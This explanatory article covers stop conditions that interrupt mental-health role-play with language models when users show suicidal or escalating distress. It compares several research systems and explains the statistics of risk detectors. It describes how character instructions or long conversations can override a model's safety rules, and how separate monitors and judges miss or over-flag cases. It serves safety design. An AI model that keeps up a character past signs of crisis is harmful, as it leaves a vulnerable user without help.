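# Safety Stop Conditions in Mental-Health Role-Play with Language Models

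## What a stop condition is and why role-play needs one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting how a piece of writing will continue. Millions of people now talk to them about their mental health. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites data showing that up to one in eight US adolescents do so. Some of these conversations are role-play, in which the model, the user or both speak as a character or within an invented scene. A stop condition is a rule that interrupts the scene when something in the conversation suggests that continuing could hurt the user.

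### The kinds of role-play

In probably the most familiar kind of role-play, the model plays a therapist. A few companies build chatbots for this purpose, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that general-purpose chatbots remain the default for many people in crisis. The user may ask for a counsellor, or a developer may have written the part in advance. In *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, a 2026 study of a tool that tracks how a person's thoughts change, the model plays a "warm, perceptive reflection guide" who asks one question at a time and makes no diagnoses.

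Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users talk to a simulated friend, partner or fictional person. These conversations can run for months without an agreed goal or last session.

In a rehearsal, the model plays someone the user has to face, such as a parent or an employer, and the user practises what to say. The closest clinical practice is drama therapy, in which patients work on their own difficulties by playing a part. *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (Kang, 2026) proposes giving a patient the same acting task with an AI partner and with a human one. In the sample task, the patient plays a character who must answer an unjust accusation. The design has not yet been tried with patients.

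A model can also narrate a scene the user fears, such as an exam or a party where nobody talks to them. Therapists who treat anxiety use a similar technique called imaginal exposure, and they expect the fear to rise before it falls.

Finally, language models role-play in therapeutic games. *A generative AI driven interactive narrative serious game for stress relief* (Hsu, 2026) describes Reverie, in which the player enters a recent stressful event and the system generates a scene around it. A model plays a gentle virtual therapist. Clouds cover the picture and clear as the player's answers earn points.

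Users don't keep these kinds apart. A companion can become a therapist at two in the morning without anyone changing a setting.

### How a model keeps up a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model plays a character. The developer puts hidden text before the conversation to describe the character, often with sample dialogue. The model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each token to the text before it predicts the next. The user's messages become part of the same text. The character stays consistent because consistent lines are the likely continuation of that text.

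The same mechanism lets the character change during the conversation. The hidden description is short and the conversation keeps growing, so the conversation can extend or override the description. Shanahan and colleagues note that users may cause this unintentionally. They were describing models before the extra training that companies use to make them polite and safe. That training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still continues a text. A survey, *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), finds that simple role instructions work superficially, but stable behaviour remains hard to guarantee.

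Developers often try to keep the model from ever breaking character. One prompt for video-game characters, in *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), includes the order "NEVER, under any circumstances, break character." This is harmless in a fantasy game, but in a scene about grief or failure it requires the model to keep going when somebody should check on the user.

Kang explains that people lower their defences when they speak as a character, because they can tell themselves that the line isn't theirs. This makes role-play useful, but it also means that a sentence about wanting to die may belong to the character, the user, or both. Families have already alleged that chatbots contributed to suicides. A stop condition is an instruction that overrides the scene, so that when it is unclear who is speaking, the model asks the user instead of continuing the dialogue.

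### The four parts of a stop condition

A complete stop condition includes a trigger (the signal to watch for), a threshold (how much of that signal is enough to act on), an action (what the system does next) and a rule for resuming (when the scene may resume).

In an invented example, Mara asks a model to play her brother so that she can practise telling him she won't lend him more money. The "brother" is hurt and calls her selfish. Mara writes, "Maybe it'd be easier for everyone if I just didn't wake up tomorrow." The trigger is a wish to be dead, whether Mara writes it as herself or as part of the scene. The threshold is a single statement. The model's action is to drop the brother's voice, tell her it has done so, and ask directly whether she is having thoughts of killing herself. The rule for resuming allows the rehearsal to continue if she answers no and wants to carry on. If she describes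 an intention or a plan, the scene stays closed and the system begins a handover to a human helper or service.

Suppose Mara replies that it was only a line and she's tired. Then the stop was a false alarm that took a minute of her time. If the threshold had been "states a plan", the system would not have stopped at her remark, which is fine unless she meant it, in which case the system would have missed a real case. Without a rule for resuming, that one remark would have ended her practice.

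Real systems contain rules like this, often with a part missing or vague. The prompt in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* separates moderate from high risk. Stronger or recurring thoughts of death or self-harm are moderate risk if the user states no intent, plan or means and doesn't frame suicide or self-harm as a solution. If the user does any of these things or is currently self-harming, the risk is high and the instruction is to stop.

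Reverie ties its rule to the scoring. In each round the player's score is

score = safety gate × difficulty × min(evaluation, 10)

The gate is 1 in ordinary rounds and 0 when the player's message contains clearly high-risk content, such as signs of self-harm. Difficulty is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and the evaluation is always at least 1 because Hsu gives every player a base point to limit frustration. The lowest score in an ordinary round is therefore 0.8, so a score of 0 occurs only when the gate is 0. The game then ends with no way back into the scene, and a window appears with advice to seek help from a hospital or mental health institution. The threshold is loose because it depends on what the model playing the therapist classifies as clearly high-risk. Hsu's pilot could hardly test the gate because it involved ten students playing for two weeks and excluded anyone with a diagnosed history of mental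 illness.

### From a passive wish to a plan

The most important triggers in this field are suicidal ideation, emotional escalation and stagnation. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, and clinicians commonly rank its severity with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C-SSRS—Screening* (2008) sets out five levels.

| Level | Name | What the person reports |
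|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead | Wishing not to be alive, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2 | Non-specific active thoughts | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no method, intent or plan |
| 3 | Active ideation with a method, without intent | Has thought of a way but would not act on it |
| 4 | Active ideation with some intent | Some intention to act, but no specific plan |
| 5 | Active ideation with plan and intent | Has worked out details, at least in part, and has some intention to carry them out |

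Clinicians call level 1 passive ideation. The form records behaviour separately: preparations, attempts the person broke off, attempts someone or something else interrupted, and actual attempts. It also covers self-injury without any wish to die, which is different from a suicide attempt.

The short version takes two to six questions, and the asker needs no mental health training. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, each organisation can set its own thresholds for what happens next. The scale therefore helps a designer set the trigger, with a choice of thresholds, but does not specify the action. Mara's remark is at level 1. The high-risk tier in the thought-reframing prompt begins at roughly level 3 and also includes talk of suicide as a solution, which the five levels do not.

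Saltz and Leibowicz warn that people move towards crisis and back again, "sometimes within a single conversation," so the table shouldn't be read as a fixed sequence. Repeated measurements of suicidal ideation are consistent with this. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) prompted 51 adolescents in psychiatric hospitals seven times a day for a week. Changes within the same person over time accounted for 42% of the variance in their ratings. On a scale from 4 to 20, the typical change from one rating to the next was 2.85 points, although some participants' ratings barely changed all week. The study left out adolescents at acute risk, and because it kept prompts at least an hour apart, it can't show what happens from minute to minute.

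*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) reports that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when measured with ordinary real-time surveys, but 1.4 hours when measured with high-frequency surveys. Elevated intent was shorter than elevated desire. An evening with a companion app can last 1.4 hours, so the worst of a crisis could begin and pass within one role-play.

*Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, a paper on clinical interviews, notes that a person may truthfully deny active suicidal thoughts and then develop them very quickly, with little warning. A question at the start of the scene therefore can't cover all of it, and the rule should stay in force for the rest of the evening even if Mara honestly answers "no."

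### Escalation and stagnation

Emotional escalation is distress that rises or swings sharply over successive turns, even if no message mentions death. A user rehearsing a break-up might go from nervous to tearful to unable to type a full sentence within ten minutes, and that change is the trigger. The threshold is hard to set, because rehearsing a feared scene probably doesn't help if it causes no distress at all. The trigger also doesn't have to end the role-play. When a player's reply shows an obvious emotional bias or a distorted thought, Reverie can start a short breathing game or another small exercise and then continue the conversation.

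Stagnation means the conversation continues without any change in the user's thinking, mood or next steps. One of the low-quality examples in *StoryMI* (2026), a project that generates simulated therapy sessions, shows this clearly. An anxious client settles on a breathing exercise within the first few turns. The client then keeps describing the plan and the therapist keeps praising it, in nearly the same words, until turn 15. Each reply is kind and unobjectionable on its own, so the problem is visible only across several turns.

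Drama therapists describe a patient's emotional distance from the material, an idea that loosely fits both triggers. As Kang summarises it, a patient who is too close may be overwhelmed by feeling, and one who is too far away may keep analysing without emotional contact. Useful work happens in between. Emotional escalation looks like a loss of distance, and some stagnation looks like too much of it.

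### Distorted thoughts and how therapy treats them

A cognitive distortion is a habitual error of interpretation that makes events look worse than the evidence supports. In catastrophising, a person treats the worst outcome as likely or unbearable. A student with an exam next week might think "I will definitely fail", which is Hsu's example of a thought that needs work. In self-blame, a person takes more responsibility for a bad event than the facts support. A man whose employer closes an entire office might think, "If I had worked harder, they would all still have jobs."

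Cognitive behavioural therapy is a first-line treatment for anxiety and depression, and it works on such thoughts directly. Hodson and Williamson (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, describe one common technique as "catch it, check it, change it". The man first notices the thought as a thought, then checks it by asking who decided on the closure and whether the busy teams survived. Finally, he rewrites it in a way that keeps his regret, perhaps as "I wish I'd done some things differently, and the decision was never mine." The prompt in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* follows the same principle, with instructions not to force positivity and to let users write the balanced thought themselves.

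Cognitive distortions are hard to label consistently. When Hodson and Williamson asked two practising therapists to name the distortion in short model-written stories, the therapists agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A stop condition triggered by "catastrophising" would be subject to the same disagreement. It would also fire constantly in therapeutic role-play, where voicing the distorted thought is the first step of the exercise. A thought that becomes more fixed as the scene goes on should worry a designer more.

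### Refusing, leaving the role and ending the conversation

People often use "the chatbot stopped" for three different events. In a refusal, the model declines one request, and the scene may well continue. When the model leaves the role, it drops the character but keeps talking with the user. When it ends the conversation, the user can't continue the exchange. In Mara's case, the model would refuse by declining to write the brother's next insult. The invented rule called for the model to leave the role instead. Ending the conversation would have left her alone just after she typed her remark.

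Even a refusal can hurt the user. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations, one user described feeling shame when the chatbot wouldn't discuss a subject. A mental health professional in the study expected a hopeless person to conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Users wanted the model to remain present while it refused. These accounts don't establish how often refusals do lasting damage, but they give designers good reason to worry about the wording.

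Ending the conversation carries the larger risk. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm, and that a crisis number followed by silence isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. Anthropic allows its model Claude to end some abusive or harmful conversations as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect, but directs it not to do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Reverie, by contrast, closes the game at the sign of danger.

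For most stops, leaving the role is the better default. Drama therapists already take patients out of the part at the end of a session, a step they call de-roling, and Kang wants developers to build de-roling into AI systems from the start. The change has to be plain to the user. If the model gives Mara a crisis number while still writing as her brother, it hasn't left the role.

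## How stop rules are built into role-play systems

A developer can put a stop rule in the instructions of the model that plays the character, in a separate risk classifier, or in ordinary program code that acts on the model's output, or can leave the rule to a human supervisor. The scoping review *Large Language Models Acting as Psychotherapists* covers 76 studies of language models in the therapist's role and describes mostly single sessions aimed at general well-being. Where the rule sits matters more for a companion app that people open every night, because its developer has much more reason to plan for a crisis than a team that sees each volunteer once about a mild problem.

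### Four places for the rule

The simplest way to add a stop rule is to write a few sentences into the hidden text that describes the character. The model usually works from the whole conversation, so it has the best chance of telling whether a user means a remark or is rehearsing a line. But it can only change what it writes next, unless the developer has connected it to something that can close the app or phone someone. In a long scene, the model may also stop following the rule, just as it may stop following the rest of the character's description. It has to continue the scene while judging whether the scene has gone too far. When the rule fails, the failure is hard to notice because the character gives another convincing reply.

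A written instruction may also work in one part of an application and fail in another. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) examined a chatbot that coaches people recovering from substance use to handle strong emotions. Glow uses several conversational agents, which performed differently when researchers and people in recovery probed them for risks. The study recommends separate safeguards for each phase of the coaching. A developer who tests the stop rule in the welcome chat therefore still has to test it in the role-play.

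A separate risk classifier has the same task however the story develops, because it doesn't play a character. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* calls for continuous, independent oversight because the human-like warmth that makes these tools useful also leads some users to treat them as a crisis service or clinical authority. The classifier can assess only the text that the developer passes to it. A single message is quick to score but lacks the context of the scene. The developer must also decide whether to hold the character's reply until the score is ready. Holding it slows every turn, but otherwise the character may already be answering when the warning arrives.

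Program code usually acts on the risk score. The model returns a structured output, a set of labelled fields such as "reply" and "risk level", and the code applies fixed rules to it, such as closing the scene if the risk level is "high". The code can stop anything in the application, and it takes the same action for the same label every time. But it acts only on the label, not on what the user meant, so if the model writes "moderate" for a message that should be "high", the code won't close the scene. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a supervised chatbot that completed structured assessments while keeping a therapeutic tone, but it also concludes that severity judgements need careful calibration.

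A human supervisor can notice a long silence, ask a question the designers never thought of, and end the session or call for help. But supervisors are hard to find, and *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a growing gap between the demand for mental health services and the workforce available to provide them. Supervisors can watch every conversation in a study of thirty people, but not in an app with millions of users. If they look only at flagged conversations, they can cover far more users, but they depend on the classifier or the role-playing model to raise the flag.

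### The arithmetic in Reverie

Reverie, the stress-relief game from the previous section, combines the character's instructions with program code. Each time the player answers, the game sends the message and a preset prompt to GPT-5.2, which plays the therapist. The model returns its reply, a score and the values behind the score, and the game uses them to update the screen. Hsu did not train the model further, so all the clinical judgement comes from the general model and the prompt.

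As before, the score for a turn is SafetyGate × Difficulty × min(Evaluation, 10). The evaluation has its own formula:

Evaluation = 1 + F × (C + E + P)

F is 0 if the answer is plainly off-topic or careless, and 1 otherwise. C measures how far the player has got in finding a distorted thought and building a more balanced one. E measures engagement, and P measures progress since the previous answer. C, E and P each range from 0 to 5, so the evaluation can reach 16 before the formula caps it at 10.

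Hsu's worked example is a student who is still anxious about an exam but recognises that "I will definitely fail" may be too extreme. The student plans to review the weakest chapters tonight and ask a classmate for help tomorrow. The model gives C = 5, E = 4 and P = 4. The values in the other rows below are invented.

| Turn | SafetyGate | Difficulty | F | C, E, P | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
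| The student's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5, 4, 4 | 14, cut to 10 | 10 |
| The same worry again, with no new thought | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Off-topic | 1 | 1 | 0 | any | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughtful, but with clear signs of self-harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 10 | 0 |

Only the safety gate can produce the 0 that ends the game, so a player who goes off topic or repeats the same worry keeps earning points. The progress score, P, doesn't help either, because its lowest value, 0, covers both "no improvement" and "deterioration".

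As a result, the game can treat a scene as completed when the player has only repeated the same worry. If a scene needed 50 points (an invented figure), a player earning 4 points a turn would clear all the clouds in thirteen turns. Closing the game on someone for being stuck would be unkind. But the game already records P on every turn, so a second rule could have the therapist change the question or suggest a break when P is zero for several turns in a row.

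The gate also depends on the model playing the therapist, which sets its value. The code can therefore end the game if the model recognises danger and keeps chatting, but not if it misses the danger. In Hsu's sample output, the model also fills in the total score and a separate field for safe mode, the state that ends the game. These fields should agree, but the model may fill them in inconsistently. The game rejects malformed output, but output with a gate of 0 and a score of 6 could be well formed. A few lines of code that recalculate the score from its parts would catch the contradiction.

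The game sensibly checks whether to enter safe mode before checking whether to offer a mini-game, so it shouldn't respond to a dangerous message with a tile-matching puzzle. The player can also leave at any time using an on-screen exit button.

### What the Reverie trial measured

Hsu tested the game on 20 students aged 18 to 25 with moderate or high stress and no diagnosed history of mental illness. Ten were to play for at least 15 minutes a day for 14 days, and ten carried on as usual. The main measure was the Perceived Stress Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40.

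| Group | Stress before | Stress after |
|---|---|---|
| Reverie | 28.9 | 25.8 |
| No intervention | 29.2 | 28.6 |

After adjusting for the starting scores, Hsu found a significant difference between the groups (p = .016). The players' daily stress ratings also fell faster. The comparison group only rated their stress, so the benefit could have come from the therapist's questions, from playing any game, or from expecting to feel better. Hsu acknowledges this and wants a trial against a similar game without AI.

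The students also filled in a questionnaire on how they think about bad events. Catastrophising fell among the players, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Self-blame also trended downward, without a significant difference. Three helpful habits improved significantly: turning attention to pleasant things, finding something positive in an event, and putting it in perspective. With ten people in each group, the results can't rule out that the game made self-blame worse for one or two players.

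Hsu doesn't report whether safe mode was ever triggered. If all ten players kept to the schedule, they played for at least 35 hours in total, and a count of the turns with a gate of 0 would have been informative. Any stops could have been checked for false alarms. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret because of whom the trial excluded, and someone would have had to read the conversations to find missed cases.

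### Three graded rules

Reverie's gate is either open or shut, whereas Thought-GPS, the thought-reframing tool in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, distinguishes three levels of risk. The team separated ordinary distress from acute danger after a clinical psychologist tried the prototype. At low risk, meaning vague or passive distress without intent, the model responds briefly and warmly, then continues the exercise. At moderate risk, it acknowledges what the user wrote, checks in gently once, and continues at a slower pace. At high risk, it stops the exercise, expresses concern, gives crisis information, and tells the user that a member of the team will contact them.

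Program code enforces the stop at the highest risk level. The conversation moves through fixed stages, from finding a stressful thought to rewriting it, and on every turn the model returns its reply, the next stage and a risk level. If the risk level is acute, the code pauses the exercise and blocks the move to the next stage. A simpler set of rules takes over if the structured output fails. One weakness is the prompt's instruction to judge the latest message, although "recurring" thoughts of death are one of the signs of moderate risk. The model can detect a recurrence only from the earlier messages the system includes.

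In the study, a trained interviewer also watched each of the 30 participants live over Zoom and could pause or end the session. The team states that it didn't rely on the model's risk assessment to keep participants safe. No interviewer stopped a session, and the model flagged no acute risk, so the top level was never used. The researchers could have kept the prompt's promise that a team member would reach out. If another developer copied the prompt into an app with no staff, that promise would be false, and the user reading it might be in crisis.

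In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) describe a speaking avatar that practises acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts and act on their values. It is meant for use under a clinician's supervision. A separate model sorts each thing the user says into one of three classes. "Safe" lets the conversation continue. "Crisis" covers suicidal ideation and intent to self-harm. "Unsafe to interact" covers active delusions, hallucinations and mania, which talking to a language model might worsen.

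The system responds differently to the two dangerous classes. In a crisis, it ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers, and locks the user out until a clinician has reviewed the case. When it classifies a user as unsafe to interact with, it gives a fixed message suggesting that talking to the AI may not be helpful right now, but the user can keep talking. Kamber and colleagues don't explain why delusions get a much weaker response than suicidal thoughts, though the weaker response does less harm if the alarm is false.

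False alarms seem likely in role-play, because the safety model receives only the user's current statement. In one example, a person says they are dead and can't understand why everyone is acting normally. The system gives this a risk score of 0.85 as possible psychosis, although it would be an ordinary line for a user playing a ghost.

Timing is a second difficulty. The avatar starts generating its answer while the safety model is still working, which keeps the conversation natural but means the analysis of one statement can only affect the reply to the next. The analysis takes 1.93 seconds on average, and the avatar begins speaking almost as soon as the first words of its answer are ready, so it could be partway through an in-character reply when the safety model flags a crisis. A developer could delay the voice by two seconds, which seems a small drawback in a mental-health setting.

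Eleven mental health professionals rated the system's replies higher than those of human therapists, at 5.30 versus 3.52 on a seven-point scale. They judged isolated replies, and the evaluation did not include the safety monitor, which Kamber and colleagues say needs dedicated testing.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) built the graded rule in *LETGAMES* around frustration and tiredness. Their system creates story games that train memory, attention and other abilities in people with cognitive impairment. One group of model agents runs the story, while another gives hints and monitors the player's emotions. The emotional agent classifies the player's emotional state as one of eight, from "calm" to "anxious", based on the player's words, success rate, reply time, number of hints and length of play.

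Its prompt sets unusually concrete thresholds. The agent treats three or more failures in a row as a sign of frustration. It treats more than 20 minutes of play with worsening results on simple tasks as a sign of fatigue, and responds by suggesting a break and listing what the player has achieved. A reply that takes over 30 seconds may indicate confusion, anxiety or fatigue, though some players in this group may just type slowly. If the player is mildly anxious, the agent reassures them that the task is meant to be tricky. If the anxiety is severe, it begins what Shi and colleagues call a Stop Protocol, in which it either halts the task and leads a breathing exercise or moves the player to an easier, more familiar scene.

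This is the only one of the four systems with a planned way for a distressed player to return to the activity. There is also some evidence that its emotional agent helps. When the agent was removed, the share of sessions free of intense negative emotion fell from 98.4% to 80.3%, and the success rate in relieving anxiety fell from 94.2% to 72.5%. But these figures come from sessions with simulated users, and a model rated the sessions. Other tests used healthy people acting as patients, and none of the tests included real patients.

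The eight states don't include suicidal thoughts, which is a serious omission. Shi and colleagues note that depressive symptoms affect about 30% of people with cognitive impairment, and they gave such symptoms to 30% of their simulated patients.

### The same remark in four systems

| System | What judges the danger | What interrupts the activity | What happens next | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
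| Reverie | The model playing the therapist | Clearly high-risk content | The game ends with advice to seek help | None within that game |
| Thought-GPS | The model guiding the exercise | Suicide or self-harm as a solution, stated intent, a plan, means or timing, or current self-harm | The exercise pauses, with crisis information and a human contact | No stated rule |
| Mind Companion | A separate model | Suicidal ideation or intent to self-harm | The conversation ends with emergency numbers | After a clinician's review |
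| LETGAMES | A separate emotional agent | Severe anxiety or repeated failure | A breathing exercise or an easier scene | When the player is calmer |

Each system would probably respond differently to Mara's remark that it might be easier for everyone if she just didn't wake up tomorrow. In Reverie, the game closes if the model classifies the remark as "clearly" high-risk. Otherwise, she may earn points for a sincere answer.

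In Thought-GPS, the model could reasonably label the remark passive distress without intent and continue after a kind word. It could also decide that "easier for everyone" presents death as a solution, which would stop the exercise. The code acts on whichever label the model chooses.

Mind Companion would be the most likely to stop, since a wish to be dead counts as suicidal ideation on the Columbia scale. It would also cause Mara the most trouble if she had only been rehearsing, because she couldn't explain herself until a clinician had looked at the case, perhaps the next morning. LETGAMES has no suitable label. It might label her "anxious", the nearest one, and have the storyteller guide her through three deep breaths.

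The closest any of these rules comes to asking Mara what she meant is the single gentle check-in at Thought-GPS's middle level.

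## Detecting suicidal intent

Each of those four systems acts on a label such as "high risk" or "crisis", so its response to Mara depends on how accurately her remark is labeled. The label usually comes from a detector that scores the text, and code then compares the score with a threshold.

### From a message to a decision

The developer first chooses whether the detector gets the latest message, the last few turns or the whole conversation. The final step, comparing the detector's score with a threshold, is crude. With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.52 stops the scene and one that scores 0.48 doesn't, even if a clinician would see no difference between them.

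The simplest detector is a list of key phrases, such as "suicide" and "kill myself". A message scores 1 if it includes any of them and 0 otherwise. A list takes little compute, and anyone can see why it fired. But it would miss Mara's remark, because no single phrase in "easier for everyone if I just didn't wake up tomorrow" is alarming enough to list. It would also stop the role-play if a man mentioned that his father died by suicide in 1998.

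A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless. Software first converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Training then adjusts the classifier until dangerous examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. Mara's remark could score high because it resembles "I wish I could fall asleep for good", even if nobody in the training data used her words. If the examples all came from people writing as themselves, the classifier may misjudge a line spoken in character, a problem that the research organisation Transluce has examined.

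A developer can also prompt a language model with a clinical scale. For example, the developer might give the model the five levels of the Columbia scale and the conversation so far, and ask which level fits best. This detector can take account of who is speaking and what came before, but it is slower and more expensive, and may give a different answer if the developer runs it twice. The scale is also meant to be scored after someone has asked its questions. Mara hasn't said whether she has a method in mind, so the model can't tell level 1 from level 3 without guessing. A low score may be most useful as a trigger for the system to ask her about this.

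A model judge can give different answers about the same conversation, so one approach is to run it several times and count how often it flags the conversation. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They ran the judge four times on each conversation and used the number of flags as a score from 0 to 4. In 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the judge flagged 576 at least once but only 258 at least three times. Clinicians found no case among the other 318 in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources. The team used a threshold of three flags for the next batch.

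### Sensitivity, specificity and rare events

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each missed case or false alarm does.

Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common the danger is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 1.2 million people a week. At a rate of 0.15%, 150 of every 100,000 users would show these signs. For illustration, suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

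| | Shows intent | Doesn't show intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142 | 998 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 98,852 | 98,860 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

The detector finds almost everyone it should, yet only about one flag in eight is right. The general formula, with all values written as fractions, is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

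At a base rate of 0.0015, perfect sensitivity would add only eight correct flags and raise the share of flags that are correct from 12.5% to 13%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false flags to about 100 and make nearly six in ten flags correct. Specificity has the larger effect because people without suicidal intent far outnumber those with it, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

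The example gives each user one verdict, but in a role-play the detector may judge every message. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each message, and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation with thirty user messages has a 26% chance of at least one stop. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. Even so, a developer who reads "99% specificity" needs to know whether it was measured per message, per conversation or per user.

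A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful if each flag triggers only one direct question. 998 people would then answer a question they didn't need. The same detector would be intolerable if every flag locked the user out until a clinician had reviewed the case, as happens in Mind Companion.

### What happened in 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues measured something close to that table by having clinicians review 600 conversations, chosen at random from 20,000 on Ash, without knowing how the judge had labelled them. The clinicians found suicidal or self-injury content in six. The judge had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, which gives it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%.

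Six of the Ash judge's eleven flags were right, which is far better than one in eight. Most of the improvement comes from the higher base rate. Risk appeared in 1% of the Ash conversations, compared with 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, though the ChatGPT figure is a share of people rather than conversations. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of the Ash judge's flags would be right. A developer can't expect the precision measured in a mental-health app to hold in a general chatbot or a fantasy game.

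With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. All six users received crisis resources, and from this the team calculates that failures to provide them affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of the users at risk went without help. The sample is too small to rule that out.

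In the wider audit, the model judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations. Ash's separate risk classifier, which was trained on embeddings, had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the remaining 344 and confirmed risk in 80. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases the judge found, since some of its 456 flags may have been false alarms.

In 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot itself gave the user crisis resources. This is good evidence for using two detectors that work differently. The other three cases involved self-injury, not suicidal thoughts, and in one of them the only sign was an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. The audit could not find cases that the judge overlooked, so the small random sample matters. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so an audit by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

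### Expressed intent and future attempts

A detector of expressed intent classifies whether a person's text indicates a wish to die, or an intention or plan to attempt suicide. Experts can check the result by reading the same text. Predicting whether the person will later attempt suicide is a different task, and clinicians also do it poorly. After decades of research on risk factors, forecasts of who will attempt suicide are only a little better than chance, and most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

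The low base rate of suicide attempts makes them even harder to predict. Belli and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 million attempts in the United States in 2024, or about 42,000 a week, one for every 8,000 residents. Even a detector that predicted attempts in the coming week with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than anyone can achieve, would mostly raise false alarms. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only one flag in 86 would be right.

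A stop condition doesn't need this forecast. Mara's remark is enough reason to leave the role and ask her a question, however likely she is to act on it. A system also shouldn't treat a low score as proof that somebody is safe, because the score describes only what the person has written so far.

### Where experts draw the line

There is no perfect reference standard even for judging the text. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) worked with psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience to define six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour. A seventh label covers messages that show no crisis. The categories describe what a message contains, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez does not claim that they predict what happens next.

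The team collected more than 239,000 user inputs from 12 public datasets and selected 2,252. Four experts independently labelled 206 of these. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.55). When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. They disagreed much less about suicidal ideation, which is encouraging for a stop condition that targets it.

Three language models labelled the same 206 inputs. The best of them, gpt-4o-mini, agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.65, higher than the experts' agreement with one another. This doesn't show that the model understands suicide risk better than the experts do, because it may assign the label that most experts would choose, while each expert's labels also reflect individual habits.

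The team then used gpt-4o-mini to label the other 2,046 inputs. It labeled 18.6% of them as suicidal ideation, more than a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%. This high share is sensible because a test needs plenty of difficult cases, but a detector's flags will be right far more often on such a set than in ordinary use.

Five models also replied to these inputs, and gpt-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Its rating was within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Harmful replies were very rare from gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp and much more common from gpt-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and grok-4-fast. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is old. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly, and none had earlier conversation to help interpret them.

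### Testing with simulated users

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests chatbots over whole conversations. A language model plays a user, the chatbot replies, and a model judge rates the result. Researchers and clinicians at the mental-health company Spring Health developed the test with some university colleagues. Its 2026 version has 100 user profiles: 30 each at high, medium and low suicide risk, and 10 with no risk. The profiles also vary in how openly the simulated user talks about suicidal thoughts.

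The judge rates five things: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects the limits of AI. A chatbot that responds to Mara's remark with sympathy but never asks what she meant would score poorly on confirming risk. The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds in an area determines that area's rating, so a developer can see which mistake lowered the score.

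The first version of the judge was far too generous. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), it gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. The judge agreed with clinicians least on how well the chatbot had asked about suicide risk, matching them in 41% of ratings. Clinicians also often disagreed with one another.

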